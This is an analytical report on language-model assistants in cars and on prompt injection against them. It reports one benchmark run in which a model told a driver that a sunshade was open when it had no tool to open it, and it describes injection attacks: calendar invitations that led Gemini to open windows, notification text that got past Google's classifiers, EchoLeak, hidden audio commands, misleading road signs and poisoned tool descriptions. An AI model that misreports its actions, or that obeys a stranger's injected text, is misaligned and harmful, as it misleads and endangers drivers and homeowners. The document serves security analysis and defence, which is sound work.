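Google warns on its help page that Gemini can make mistakes and that drivers should not rely on it for critical information or "safety-related matters while driving". Drivers can follow this advice when deciding whether to believe an answer, but it is harder to follow when the assistant acts. Turning on the defroster, for example, is safety-related because it affects whether the driver can see through the windscreen.

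Google asks the driver to confirm some actions. Kim describes two features planned for Android Auto on certain phones. In the first, Gemini prepares a DoorDash order, but the driver has to tap the screen to place it. In the second, when a friend texts to ask for an address, the software finds it in the driver's messages, email or calendar and offers to send it with a single tap. By contrast, Google shows Gemini changing the temperature without asking first.

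It makes sense for an assistant to ask before spending money but not before warming the cabin, because drivers would soon stop using it if they had to approve every temperature change. But requiring a tap only helps if the driver pays attention, and someone watching the road may approve a reply without checking who asked for the address or what the reply contains.

### Waymo's statement about its driving system

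Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has made the clearest claim that its assistant is separate from the system that drives the car. Passengers in its Ojai vehicles can press an icon and ask Gemini to set the air conditioning or tell them about a landmark. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) states that Gemini operates "entirely independently of the Waymo Driver", the driving system, and stays inactive until a passenger chooses to use it.

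If the claim is accurate, a passenger who tricks Gemini could make the cabin uncomfortable but could not affect the steering. That boundary is the most important one in a car where nobody is ready to take the wheel, but Google does not explain how Waymo enforces it. Two programs on the same computer could be called independent if neither normally sends the other data, but an attacker would find it much harder to get from one system to the other if they ran on separate computers with no connection between them. The head units described in the previous section often had connections that their designers had not considered dangerous.

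Waymo's Gemini also seems to have access to less content. Google's examples involve the cabin, nearby cafes and local history, but not the passenger's messages or email. Web pages and business listings are still untrusted content, but a stranger could target a particular passenger much more easily by sending them a message or an email.

### BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Chinese makers

Stappen and colleagues mention windows and lighting in connection with assistants from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, which goes beyond what Tesla and Google have announced for Grok and Gemini. A window closing on a child's hand is more serious than a hot cabin, so power windows commonly have their own protection against trapping.

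In January 2024, Volkswagen announced that it was adding ChatGPT to its IDA voice assistant. IDA controlled the air conditioning and navigation itself and passed a question to ChatGPT only when IDA could not answer it. Volkswagen stated that ChatGPT had no access to vehicle data. Under this arrangement, a misled ChatGPT can give a bad answer but cannot issue a tool call. It also can't help with a vague request for a warmer cabin, and handling such requests is one of the main reasons for putting a language model in a car. Tesla began with a similar arrangement and dropped it within a year, so a carmaker's early description may not hold for later software.

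In China, language-model assistants are now standard even in cheaper cars, according to Electrek. The China Society of Automotive Engineers expects drivers to deal with one main agent while several others work behind it, according to a report cited in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). Each handoff of text between agents would add a point where the receiving agent has to determine whose request it is handling.

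| Assistant | What it can read | What it can operate | Separation the maker states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in Teslas, July 2025 | The driver's questions | Nothing in the car | Issues no commands to the car |
| Grok in Teslas, February 2026 | The driver's requests | Navigation | No other car controls; conversations not linked to the vehicle |
| Grok in Teslas, September 2026 | Email, calendar and files, if the driver connects them | Navigation, calls, music, climate control, glovebox and reportedly some settings | None announced between accounts and vehicle functions |
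| Gemini on Android Auto | Texts, Gmail, calendar, notes and Maps | Navigation, calls, messages and media | Driver confirms food orders with a tap |
| Gemini with Google built-in, including GM cars | Texts, Maps, owner's manual and battery state; Gmail, Calendar and Google Home planned | Navigation, messages, media, climate control, defroster and, in some cars, seats | Owner must opt in; warning against relying on it for safety |
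| Gemini in Waymo's Ojai | Passenger's requests and information about the surroundings | Cabin functions such as air conditioning | Independent of the driving system |
| BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen assistants | Varies | Climate control, windows and lighting, as a group | Volkswagen in 2024: ChatGPT has no access to vehicle data |
| Lynk & Co Z20 | Spoken commands | Interior lights and, until February 2026, headlights while moving | Since the update, only manual switch-off of headlights while moving |

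In the last column, Waymo and Volkswagen describe limits on what a misled model could reach, and Lynk & Co describes a limit on one function. Tesla's anonymity promise and Google's warning would not stop any tool call. None of the statements includes a rule that removes the assistant's access to vehicle controls once it has read text from a stranger.

### Why access to a driver's Google apps matters

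In October 2026 Google brought Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, which lets Gemini use information from the user's Google apps. The feature will also reach cars with Google built-in "in the coming months", according to *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Gemini could already read email on Android Auto. Kim (2025), in *Gemini is here for Android Auto*, suggested asking it to find a hotel's address in the inbox and navigate there, or to summarise unread messages. A driver who makes these requests knows that the answer comes from email. But an assistant that draws on several apps to personalise its answers may consult an email the driver never mentioned, so the driver is less likely to guess why an answer is odd.

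The move to the built-in version matters more. The five uses that Kim proposed for Android Auto were stops, messages, email and notes, music, and conversation, none of which involved a vehicle control. A prompt injection there could still leak private information or send the driver to the wrong place, but it could not change the heating. In a car with Google built-in, the assistant would read the same emails and could also adjust the climate control, the defroster and, in some models, the seats.

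If a driver asks the assistant to prepare for a weekend trip, Gemini might reasonably look for the hotel booking, check the calendar, set the destination and warm the cabin. The same search could return a stranger's email about the trip. The model would then have both the stranger's text and the vehicle tools available while working on one request, and the driver could not tell from the request that an outsider had contributed to it.

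Email also suits an attacker better than text messages do. Many people's email addresses are public, and an email can be long and contain text the recipient doesn't see on the screen. Spam filters remove much of what strangers send, but engineers built them mainly to catch fraud and advertising aimed at people.

Releasing Personal Intelligence on Android Auto first gives Google some protection, because it can see how the feature behaves for drivers before it reaches an assistant with vehicle controls. The gap may be short, however. Engadget tried Google's new features on a phone and in a Volvo EX60 with Google built-in, and reported in *Android Auto's big 2026 makeover is Gemini at its most practical* (2026) that most of them would be available on both.

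### Agents that reach the car from outside

Tesla's Fleet API, a programming interface for outside developers, lets apps the owner has authorised send commands through Tesla's back end, such as unlocking the doors or starting the climate control. Hobbyists have published software that lets language models use these commands as tools, so an owner can already ask a general-purpose chatbot to warm up the car. It is unclear how many owners use this software.

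An agent like this may be able to do more than the assistant in the cabin. Tesla's release notes do not list door locks among Grok's controls, but an owner can authorise an outside agent to send lock commands. If that agent also reads the owner's email for unrelated reasons, neither the carmaker nor the company behind the model chose to combine email access with control of the locks, and the owner may not have thought of it as a security decision.

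Grok Bot resembles such an agent because it runs in the cloud and uses the owner's accounts. The published descriptions mention access to email, calendars and shops, but not to Tesla's remote commands. According to IT之家, it confirms the drink and price with the driver before ordering coffee. It would also make sense for an agent to ask for confirmation before locking or unlocking the doors.

### The Z20 headlight crash

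The best-known accident involving an assistant's control over a car's functions began with a misread command, not an attack. On the night of 25 February 2026, someone driving a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, on a highway in China asked the car to turn off the reading light. The headlights went off as well. The driver tried to turn them back on, but the system replied that it could not complete the operation, and the car hit a guardrail.

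The dashcam video spread quickly online. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that the software had apparently taken a request about the reading lamps as a request about every light in the car. It bases the link between the darkness and the crash on the driver's report of not seeing the barrier. In a post the following evening, Lynk & Co executive Mu Jun acknowledged that a voice command had switched off the headlights of a moving Z20 and apologised, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*.

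Mu Jun also announced that the company had already updated the voice control system over the air. After the update, drivers could turn off a moving car's headlights only manually. Lynk & Co did not formally recall the cars, though some experts argued that it should have for transparency, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026).

Some owners found the quick response reassuring. Others told Global Times that a flaw in such a basic safety function should never have occurred. Zhang Xiang of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association attributed the incident to problems with voice recognition and control logic. Zhang saw it as a stage in the development of intelligent cars rather than a failure of product quality, and expects voice recognition to take another five to ten years or more to mature.

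This defence is only partly convincing, because a rule that keeps the headlights on while the car is moving does not depend on better speech recognition, which may well take years. Lynk & Co wrote and distributed such a rule in about a day.

Other makers had apparently left out the rule too. Owners of Zeekr and Deepal cars found that broad requests to turn off the lights worked despite the built-in protections, according to InsideEVs, which cites the news site CnEVPost. Zeekr belongs to Geely, as Lynk & Co does, but Deepal belongs to a competitor, Changan, so the fault was probably not confined to one company's software. The owners' own tests do not show how many models or software versions had the problem.

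### Was there a language model, and was there a switch?

The published accounts do not show whether the Z20's assistant used a language model. Gasgoo identifies the car's software as LYNK Flyme Auto but does not mention a language model. InsideEVs describes a natural-language request and warns that AI can misinterpret ambiguous commands, but does not name a model either. Zhang's reference to voice recognition and control logic would fit an older system without a language model equally well.

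Older voice systems and language models can both make this mistake. An older system matches the driver's words to a fixed list of commands and might match "light" too broadly. A language model might understand the sentence but choose the wrong tool or leave out the detail that limits the command to one lamp. This evidence doesn't justify citing the Z20 crash as a language-model failure, although several features of the crash would be the same if it were one.

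The accounts also do not establish what else the driver could have done. Mu Jun's promise that drivers can still switch off the headlights manually implies a non-voice control, but this could be a stalk, a button or a menu item on the central screen. InsideEVs describes an attempt to restore the lights by voice, while Global Times mentions only that attempts failed. Caixin Global connects the crash to carmakers' habit of replacing buttons with screens, which Chinese regulators had two weeks earlier proposed to restrict. This connection does not show that the Z20 had no physical switch.

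The difference affects how much the assistant is to blame. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 28 metres every second. A driver who can reach a familiar switch without looking may be without lights for a second or two, but finding a touchscreen menu in the dark may take long enough for the car to leave the road.

### Too much authority, without an attacker

Whatever software the Z20 used, it had more authority than it needed, a flaw security engineers call excess authority. Drivers rarely want to turn off their headlights at highway speed, and those who do can use a manual control. The voice function therefore offered almost no benefit while the car was moving, and one misunderstanding made it dangerous. The usual remedy is to remove such a function or restrict it to situations where it is useful.

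The assistant could turn the headlights off but apparently could not turn them on when the driver needed them. The reverse would be safer, since headlights that come on by mistake are at worst a nuisance. Carmakers could apply the same reasoning to other functions by letting an assistant close the glovebox or turn on the defroster more freely than it can open the glovebox or turn off the defroster.

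In terms of the "I'm cold" example, the mistake occurred at the stage where software interprets language, and no later stage caught it. The request to turn off the headlights was presumably valid and came from an authorised component, so the ordinary code carried it out. The Z20 had no safeguard like the Jeep's speed interlock to prevent its voice system from turning off the headlights.

The update added such an interlock. Lynk & Co described the change as an improvement to the voice control system, which suggests that the interlock is in that software. If so, an attacker who controlled the head unit might still be able to turn off the lights without using voice control. An interlock in the control unit that operates the headlights would apply to requests from any source.

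The crash does not show whether prompt injection works on cars, because the driver spoke the command and no account mentions a message, web page or other outside text. For an injection to work, the assistant would also have to follow words from someone who has no authority over the car. The crash gives no evidence of how often that happens, or even of whether the Z20's assistant reads anything that strangers write.

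The crash does show what could happen if an injection succeeded. Before the update, if a stranger had caused the assistant to make the same request, the car would have carried it out, just as it did when the assistant misunderstood the driver. Since the update, the interlock should refuse the request in both cases, because it depends on whether the car is moving and not on the software working out what the driver meant.

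## Prompt injection shown on assistants in everyday use

As of December 2026, searches of the English and Chinese web, news sites and academic preprints found no public report of prompt injection against the assistant in a production car. The searches did not cover vulnerability databases or conference programmes directly, so they could have missed a short notice or a talk. The closest evidence comes from assistants on phones and office computers, including Gemini, which Google now also offers in cars.

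### Why the lack of a public case proves little

*2025年度智能网联汽车漏洞态势分析报告* (2026), a survey by the Chinese security company 泽鹿安全 and its partners, draws on 18 hacking contests and exercises with 792 participants. It analyses 834 flaws and covers 75 models from 22 brands. Prompt injection appears in its chapter on risks for the coming year, rather than among its findings. 泽鹿安全 warns that a car's assistant may take in speech from outside the car, Bluetooth calls, audio playback and web pages. The company advises makers to test whether such input can unlock the doors, open the boot or windows, change the destination or reveal the car's location.

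VicOne's *Invisible Commands, Real Consequences* describes an imaginary attack on a driver whose car has a built-in assistant that reads messages aloud and responds to voice commands. VicOne, which sells security products for cars, presents the scenario as an illustration of the danger, not as a test.

Researchers have also had little time to look for flaws in cars' assistants. Gemini began to reach cars with Google built-in only in April 2026, and Tesla connected Grok to drivers' email in September. People who find a flaw usually keep it secret until the company fixes it, and sometimes longer. In one Gemini case, described below, about ten months passed between the private report and publication, so a flaw found in a car this summer could easily still be secret.

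### Calendar invitations that opened windows

The closest public case is *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025). The researchers used only their own accounts to attack three assistants already in public use: Gemini on the web, the Gemini mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. Their attacker needed a laptop and the victim's email address. They wanted to challenge a common industry belief that such attacks require machine-learning expertise, expensive hardware or inside knowledge of the model.

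The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document that contained instructions for the assistant. The instructions took effect only when the victim asked an everyday question, such as what was on the calendar that week.

Google Calendar doesn't always add a stranger's invitation automatically. Users can choose to have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have replied. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default setting. They also noted that the attacker might be a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whom the calendar already treats as a known sender.

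Google had built a defense against this kind of attack into Gemini. A central model called the orchestrator plans each task and passes parts of it to separate agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working context is private. However, the calendar agent has to return its results to the orchestrator, and those results included the attacker's text. The orchestrator treated that text as a request and started the home agent, which operated the device. The home agent had received a valid call from the only component allowed to make one, as the climate control does in the earlier example of a stranger's text message.

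The researchers used this method to open internet-connected windows in an apartment, switch on the boiler and turn on the lights. On Android phones, they could also make the assistant open other apps. In one demonstration it joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video of the user.

### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues rated the study's 14 scenarios with a method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. Each rating combines the likelihood of an attack with its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy.

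| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
| High | Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; switching lights on or off; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The paper rates 73% of the threats high or above, although only 10 of the 14 it lists, or 71%, have that rating. The researchers took one scenario, the disinformation attack, from earlier work. They did not demonstrate another, a worm, but argued that it was possible because they had been able to steal emails.

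They rated almost every attack "very likely", but their score measures how easy an attack is, based on factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time it requires. It doesn't estimate how many people will try one.

The researchers rated the window attack critical for its privacy risk, since someone could photograph the user at home. They rated the burglary risk one level lower, as severe. They reserved the top level of safety impact for threats to life, such as a remote hijacking of the user's car during a drive, and none of the 14 scenarios reached it. The researchers therefore showed that a stranger's text can move physical objects through a production assistant, but the harm they demonstrated was much less serious than a car crash.

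### Google's fixes and a way around them

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifier models that try to detect malicious text. Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working on its own products. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, the security expert Schneier (2025) called the study "really good research on practical attacks".

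Nassi and colleagues estimated that a suitable combination of defences would make each type of attack unlikely and reduce the risk to medium or lower. They reasoned that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. They did not test this estimate, and Google's defences were not exactly the ones they had proposed.

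In August 2025 SafeBreach, the security company where one of the three researchers worked, privately reported that instructions could get past Google's defences and reach Gemini through phone notifications from WhatsApp, Slack and SMS. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, an attacker could again control home devices and start Zoom calls. The attacker could also make Gemini present false messages as if they came from trusted contacts, or alter its long-term memory so that the effects continued in later conversations.

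Google improved its classifiers in November 2025 to stop the attack. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that SafeBreach published the details on June 3, 2026, and had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw outside research.

This attack is more relevant to drivers than the first because it worked when a user asked Gemini to read out notifications. Gemini could process part of a message without reading it aloud, so a driver who listened to every word might have heard nothing suspicious. SecurityWeek names driving as a particular concern, but the demonstration used devices in a home, and the article does not report a test in a car.

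Google made the repair on its own servers, an advantage over the recall that followed the Jeep hack. The same classifiers may protect Gemini in cars, but Google would have to apply them to everything the car's assistant reads.

### EchoLeak and text the user never asked about

In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant searches an organisation's emails, documents and chats to answer employees' questions. The attack in the calendar study relied on the user asking about the calendar, but exploiting EchoLeak required no such request.

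The attacker only had to email an employee, and the employee did not have to open the message. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine company material. The instructions in the email could then make Copilot send internal information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had not affected any customers.

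EchoLeak resulted in stolen data and had no physical effect. It matters for cars because the assistant's own search brought the hostile text into the conversation. A driver who avoids asking about a suspicious email is still exposed if the assistant retrieves it without being asked, as Gemini could with Personal Intelligence.

Similar flaws have continued to appear. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, lists Microsoft Copilot among mature products still vulnerable to instructions in outside data. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes two data thefts that researchers demonstrated in the same week of August. One took a password from a user's inbox through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The other took chats and personal information from Grok and still worked when the article appeared, although xAI had known about it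 since June.

Tesla connected Grok to drivers' accounts the following month. It is unclear whether the version of Grok in Teslas had the same flaw or whether xAI had fixed it by then.

### What changes between a home and a car

The first half of the calendar attack would need little adaptation for a car. A driver who signs in to a Google account in the car uses the same account as on the phone, so an invitation that reaches the phone can also reach the car. Asking what is next on the calendar is also an ordinary thing to do while driving. On both the phone and the car, the model issues a tool call and other software carries it out.

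People also have more reason to rely on summaries while driving. Android's guide to Gemini on Android Auto recommends using it to summarise long group chats so that drivers don't have to look at a screen. This is safer than reading the chat at the wheel, but the driver no longer sees or hears the original wording. Kim suggests asking Gemini about restaurants along the route and whether their ribs get great reviews. Anyone can write a review, so an attacker could put a prompt injection in one without knowing the driver's email address.

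Attackers could also inject prompts through sound. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in audio for models that process sound directly, disguising their changes as natural echo. CyberInsider reports that they tested 13 open-source models and achieved average success rates of 79% to 96% across six types of attack, including unauthorised tool use. In a car, such audio could come from the radio, podcasts or phone calls, but road noise and the car's own audio processing might disrupt the attack. The results also may not apply to assistants that convert speech to text before the model receives it.

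The second half of the attack, in which the assistant operates hardware, differs more.

| | Home in the Gemini study | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Functions within reach | Windows, boiler and lights | Usually climate control, navigation and media; in some cars also windows and lights |
| Fixed rules outside the model | None stopped the demonstrated actions | Limits on values, and in some cars interlocks that depend on speed |
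| User's attention | Free to look at the phone or the device | Mostly on the road |
| Asking for confirmation | Costs the user a moment | May require a glance away from the road, or a spoken answer from a busy driver |
| Time to correct a mistake | Usually minutes or more | Sometimes a second or two |

The first two differences can make a car safer than the home in the study. A carmaker decides which functions the assistant can use, whereas a homeowner can connect almost any device to Google Home. The car may also block a dangerous command from the model, but only if the carmaker has added a rule against it. The Z20 had no such rule for its headlights before the crash.

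The same attack is worse in a car because a driver has less attention and time to spare for dealing with it. Nassi and colleagues counted switching off a light as a minor disruption to daily life because the user can easily turn it back on, but a driver on a dark road may not have time to do so.

Google plans to let Gemini control Google Home from cars with Google built-in, so an attack on a home could begin in a car without involving the car's hardware. If Gemini's defences failed, an invitation it read during a drive could open a window in the driver's house, the effect the researchers already demonstrated. The driver would be away from home and might not notice for hours.

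### How much harm the cabin functions allow

None of this is arguably car hacking in the usual sense. The assistants that Google and Tesla have put in cars can change the temperature, play music and set a destination, but their published functions don't include the brakes. A driver can turn down the heating or cancel a route. No one has reported a criminal using either Gemini attack, and there is no obvious way to make money by overheating someone's car. The criminals who infected Android head units in 2026 had much deeper access and used it for advertising fraud.

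This is a good argument against expecting prompt injection to crash today's cars. It is weaker against harms that don't require access to the driving controls. The calendar study demonstrated one such harm in a scenario where the researchers made Google Assistant answer a question about the calendar by reading out abuse and a false medical diagnosis. They rated the effect on the safety of a user at home as moderate.

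In a car, the same method could produce a false warning that the brakes had failed, and a frightened driver might stop in a motorway lane. The assistant can speak without making a tool call to the vehicle, so Android's permission check and the car's interlocks would not stop the warning. Even a harmless interruption distracts the driver. A driver may need 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 750 metres in that time. The driver can still see the road but is slower to deal with anything unexpected.

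A changed route is usually less dangerous. Drivers would notice a wrong destination on the way to work, but perhaps not in an unfamiliar city, where they depend on navigation most. The main concern is an attacker who knows the victim and wants to bring them to a particular place. Nassi and colleagues considered attackers who know the victim, such as a spouse or boss who wants to find out where the user is.

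Neither Tesla nor Google lists door locks among its assistant's functions, so the risk of a prompt injection unlocking a car comes mainly from outside agents that hold the owner's login and also read email. An injection could make such an agent unlock a parked car for a thief, and an interlock based on speed would not prevent this because the car is not moving.

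## Laboratory experiments on driving and in-car models

Researchers who attack a finished product can show that an attack works, but the maker usually changes the software soon afterwards. In a laboratory, they can run one model hundreds of times, with and without a hostile input, and measure the input's effect. The experiments so far cover simulated cabin assistants, research models that plan a car's path, and models that process sound.

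### How reliable assistants are when nobody attacks them

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret unless we also know how often the assistant makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) measured this for simulated car assistants. The researchers, from BMW and Augsburg University, had one language model play the driver while the model under test acted as the assistant.

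The assistant has 58 tools. Of these, 27 change something, such as the fan speed, the windows or the route, and 29 look something up, such as the weather or the driver's calendar. The other two change nothing in the car. The assistant must also follow 19 policies. Some forbid a state, such as having the high beams and fog lights on together, and others require a step, such as asking the driver before sending an email. A run fails if the assistant changes the wrong thing, even if it corrects the mistake later, because an unexpected movement could distract the driver.

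The January version of CAR-bench had 100 ordinary tasks, 90 that were impossible because the researchers had removed a tool, a setting or some data, and 50 with an ambiguous request. The project website gives examples where a driver asks for the sunroof to be half open. The policies require the assistant to check the weather and open the sunshade as well. One model opened both correctly but never checked the weather, so the run counted as a failure even though the driver got what they had asked for. In the impossible version of the task, which had no tool for moving the sunshade, the model opened the sunroof anyway and told the driver that the sunshade was fully open.

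The researchers ran each task three times. They counted how often a model succeeded at least once, which shows what it can do, and how often it succeeded all three times, which is closer to what a driver needs. A model with an 80% chance of success on every run would succeed at least once on 99% of tasks but all three times on only 51%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best average in the paper, succeeding all three times on 54% of tasks.

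| Task type | GPT-5, single run | At least one of three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 88% | 66% |
| Impossible | 74% | 82% | 60% |
| Ambiguous | 46% | 68% | 36% |

Some ordinary tasks must have been much harder for GPT-5 than others. It completed 66% of them three times running, but would have completed only about 44% if every task had carried the same 76% chance of success. This pattern could help an attacker, because a weakness that appears nearly every time is easier to exploit than one that appears at random.

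Kirmayr and colleagues found that in about 80% of the ordinary tasks GPT-5 persistently failed, it had acted before gathering the information it needed. They describe a tension between completing a request and following the rules, in which models tend to favour completion. However, the simulated driver's errors alone prevented GPT-5 from passing all five runs on 6% to 9% of tasks, depending on the task type.

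Newer scores are higher, but how much higher depends on the tasks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, an August report from a team that includes researchers at Xiaomi, found that GPT-5.5 passed 59.9% of the public tasks in all three runs. The score rose to 94.5% when they gave it written guidance, which another model had drafted by comparing successful and failed runs. But the guidance came from the same tasks used to measure the improvement. On a contest's hidden tasks, their system with GPT-5.6-Sol took first place with a score of 70%, which means it failed at least once in three attempts on about 30% of the tasks.

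A carmaker may not choose the most reliable model, because drivers won't wait long for an answer. In the January tests, GPT-5 took about 23 seconds per call, and one request can require several calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash took about one second but succeeded on every attempt at only 48% of ordinary tasks. The contest now has a track that rewards low latency, according to *Policy as Code* (2026), which describes a system for that track.

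CAR-bench also relies on the model to follow every policy. Kirmayr and colleagues point out that a production car would typically recheck safety-critical actions with fixed rules, so some of the failures they counted would never reach the hardware.

Such a check is particularly useful when an action should be left to the driver. The authorisation test by Afroze and colleagues had 20 such scenarios, including a request to turn off lane assist at highway speed. Switching off a moving car's headlights, as the Z20 did, arguably belongs with them. GPT-4o chose correctly in 13 of the 20, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 16 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 17. Many of the errors were mild. GPT-4o wrongly carried out only two requests in the whole test, so at least five of its seven errors in these scenarios were safer responses, such as refusing or asking for confirmation.

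### Misleading signs and models that drive

A driving model's mistakes can be more serious, and an attacker may need only a printed sign to cause one. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether text in a camera's view could change the decisions of vision-language models. They assumed that the attacker knew the vehicle's task and the model's standing instructions and could place a sign in view, but couldn't touch the vehicle or hack its software.

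The researchers, most of them at UC Santa Cruz, used GPT-4o and InternVL, an open model, for three tasks. In the driving task, a research system called DriveLM answered questions about a street scene and decided what the car should do. In one drone task, a drone chose a roof for an emergency landing. In the other, a tracking system called CloudTrack looked for a particular vehicle from the air. The driving task used real photographs and the drone tasks used simulators, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

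They also tested printed signs in a university building. Another robot blocked a small robot car's way, so the right decision was to stop. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the decision the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the researchers tested the signs on images they had not used when preparing them.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
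|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a vehicle from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The rates for the robot car come from photographs of the scene taken in different lighting and with the obstacle in different positions. UC Santa Cruz reports that the signs also overrode the car's navigation as it drove through the building.

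The comparison photographs contained no sign, rather than a blank one, so the extra object itself could have confused the models. GPT-4o's explanations make this unlikely. In one case it identified the robot ahead and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe.

Most of these tests measured single decisions. In one simulation, the drone kept flying, so each decision affected what its camera captured next. Without a sign, the drone always landed on a clear roof rather than one covered in debris. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

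Not every sign works, though. In two of the researchers' examples, someone held up a simple instruction to drive on, and DriveLM still stopped for the pedestrians in front of it. The success rates apply to signs the researchers had prepared for the purpose.

A driving model has to obey some written instructions from people it can't identify, such as the signs road workers hold up to direct traffic, so a maker can't solve the problem by stopping the model from reading. Burbano and colleagues note that autonomous vehicles already struggle with these signs. A cabin assistant can safely treat a stranger's email as having no authority over the car, but a driving model must also judge whether a sign's instruction makes sense in the circumstances.

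### Hostile text inside the driving system

Two other studies started with the hostile text already inside the driving system. *RoboDriveVLM* added it to the prompts of five model-based systems, using 5,689 frames from 250 recorded scenes. The attack's usual effect was an answer with no usable path, rather than a dangerous path. This happened in 12% of frames for DriveVLM and 44% to 51% for three others. The fifth system, which had the researchers' own defence, failed this way in only 32 frames.

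The study's average collision rates leave out unusable answers, which can make a system look safer under attack than with normal prompts. For the version of RoboDriveVLM that used cameras, lidar and radar, the collision rate was 0.14% with normal prompts and 0.10% under attack, even though more than half of its answers under attack were unusable. For this reason, the researchers added a penalty for unusable answers to their main scores. In a real car, the danger would depend on what the vehicle does when it receives no path, which the study did not test.

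The researchers also added invented but ordinary cabin chatter to the prompts, such as disagreements about maps and traffic signs. OpenEMMA, one of the five systems, then gave 2,919 unusable answers, more than the 2,490 it gave under attack. None of the other four gave more than 101. The researchers had rebuilt both OpenEMMA and DriveVLM on the same base model, so the original versions might behave differently.

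Long and Li (2025) studied multi-agent driving systems in *FuncPoison*. In one of them, AgentDriver, a perception agent finds out what is around the car using tools from a shared library, which it chooses by reading their descriptions. Agents for memory, reasoning and planning then work from the results. When Long and Li altered the tool descriptions, the perception agent chose the attacker's tool 98% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a tool with a normal description. The error reached the planning agent even though that agent never used the library.

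Long and Li used recorded scenes to compare the system's planned path with the one a human driver took. The attack increased the average distance between the two paths from 1.46 metres to 10.52 metres. They report that the attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases, but they counted any path that strayed more than 3 metres from the human's, or hit something, as a success. Without an attack, 15.5% of cases also met that definition.

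With a limit of 6 metres, the figures were 82.3% with the attack and 2.5% without it, so the attack caused large deviations. Most of these deviations did not end in a collision, but the share of planned paths that hit something rose about 18-fold, from 0.25% to 4.58%. A second system, AgentThink, gave similar results.

To do this to a real car, an attacker would first have to change the tool library, perhaps by compromising a supplier. That is much harder than sending an email. But an engineer who carefully reviews a supplier's code might pay little attention to the text that describes it.

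### Commands hidden in sound

Chen and colleagues hid instructions in audio that sounded like natural echo. In their main experiment, they tried to make each of 13 models produce ten different responses. They tested each pairing of model and response with 100 user requests that they had not used when preparing the audio, for a total of 13,000 trials. Most of the attempts failed on only one model, SpeechGPT, and the researchers attribute this to its unusually coarse representation of sound rather than to any defence.

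A separate test covered three models that can use tools. The altered audio made the models search the web, download a file, or read the user's calendar and email its contents to someone else. Success rates ranged from 59% to 100%. The lowest was for Voxtral-Mini on the calendar task, because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. A driver who listened to the question would have a chance to stop such an attack.

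Chen and colleagues needed full access to a model's internal workings to prepare the audio, which they had because the models were open. They then tried the same recordings on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, whose workings they couldn't inspect as fully. The recordings caused unauthorised tool use in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve with untested audio, because they used only recordings that had already worked on the open models. They did not test integrated devices, such as a car's built-in assistant.

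### Why honest mistakes and attacks need different tests

When there was no misleading sign in the driving task, GPT-4o was more reliable than InternVL, making the decision the attacker wanted in 2% of cases compared with 33%. With a sign, GPT-4o made that decision in 82% of cases and InternVL in 51%. A carmaker that compared the two only on ordinary scenes would therefore have chosen GPT-4o, the model that signs misled more often. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it was better at reading text.

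A benchmark such as CAR-bench averages a model's results over many plausible requests, but an attacker can look for one input that works and use it repeatedly. If a model has an independent 1% chance of obeying each hostile message, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has a 63% chance that at least one will work.

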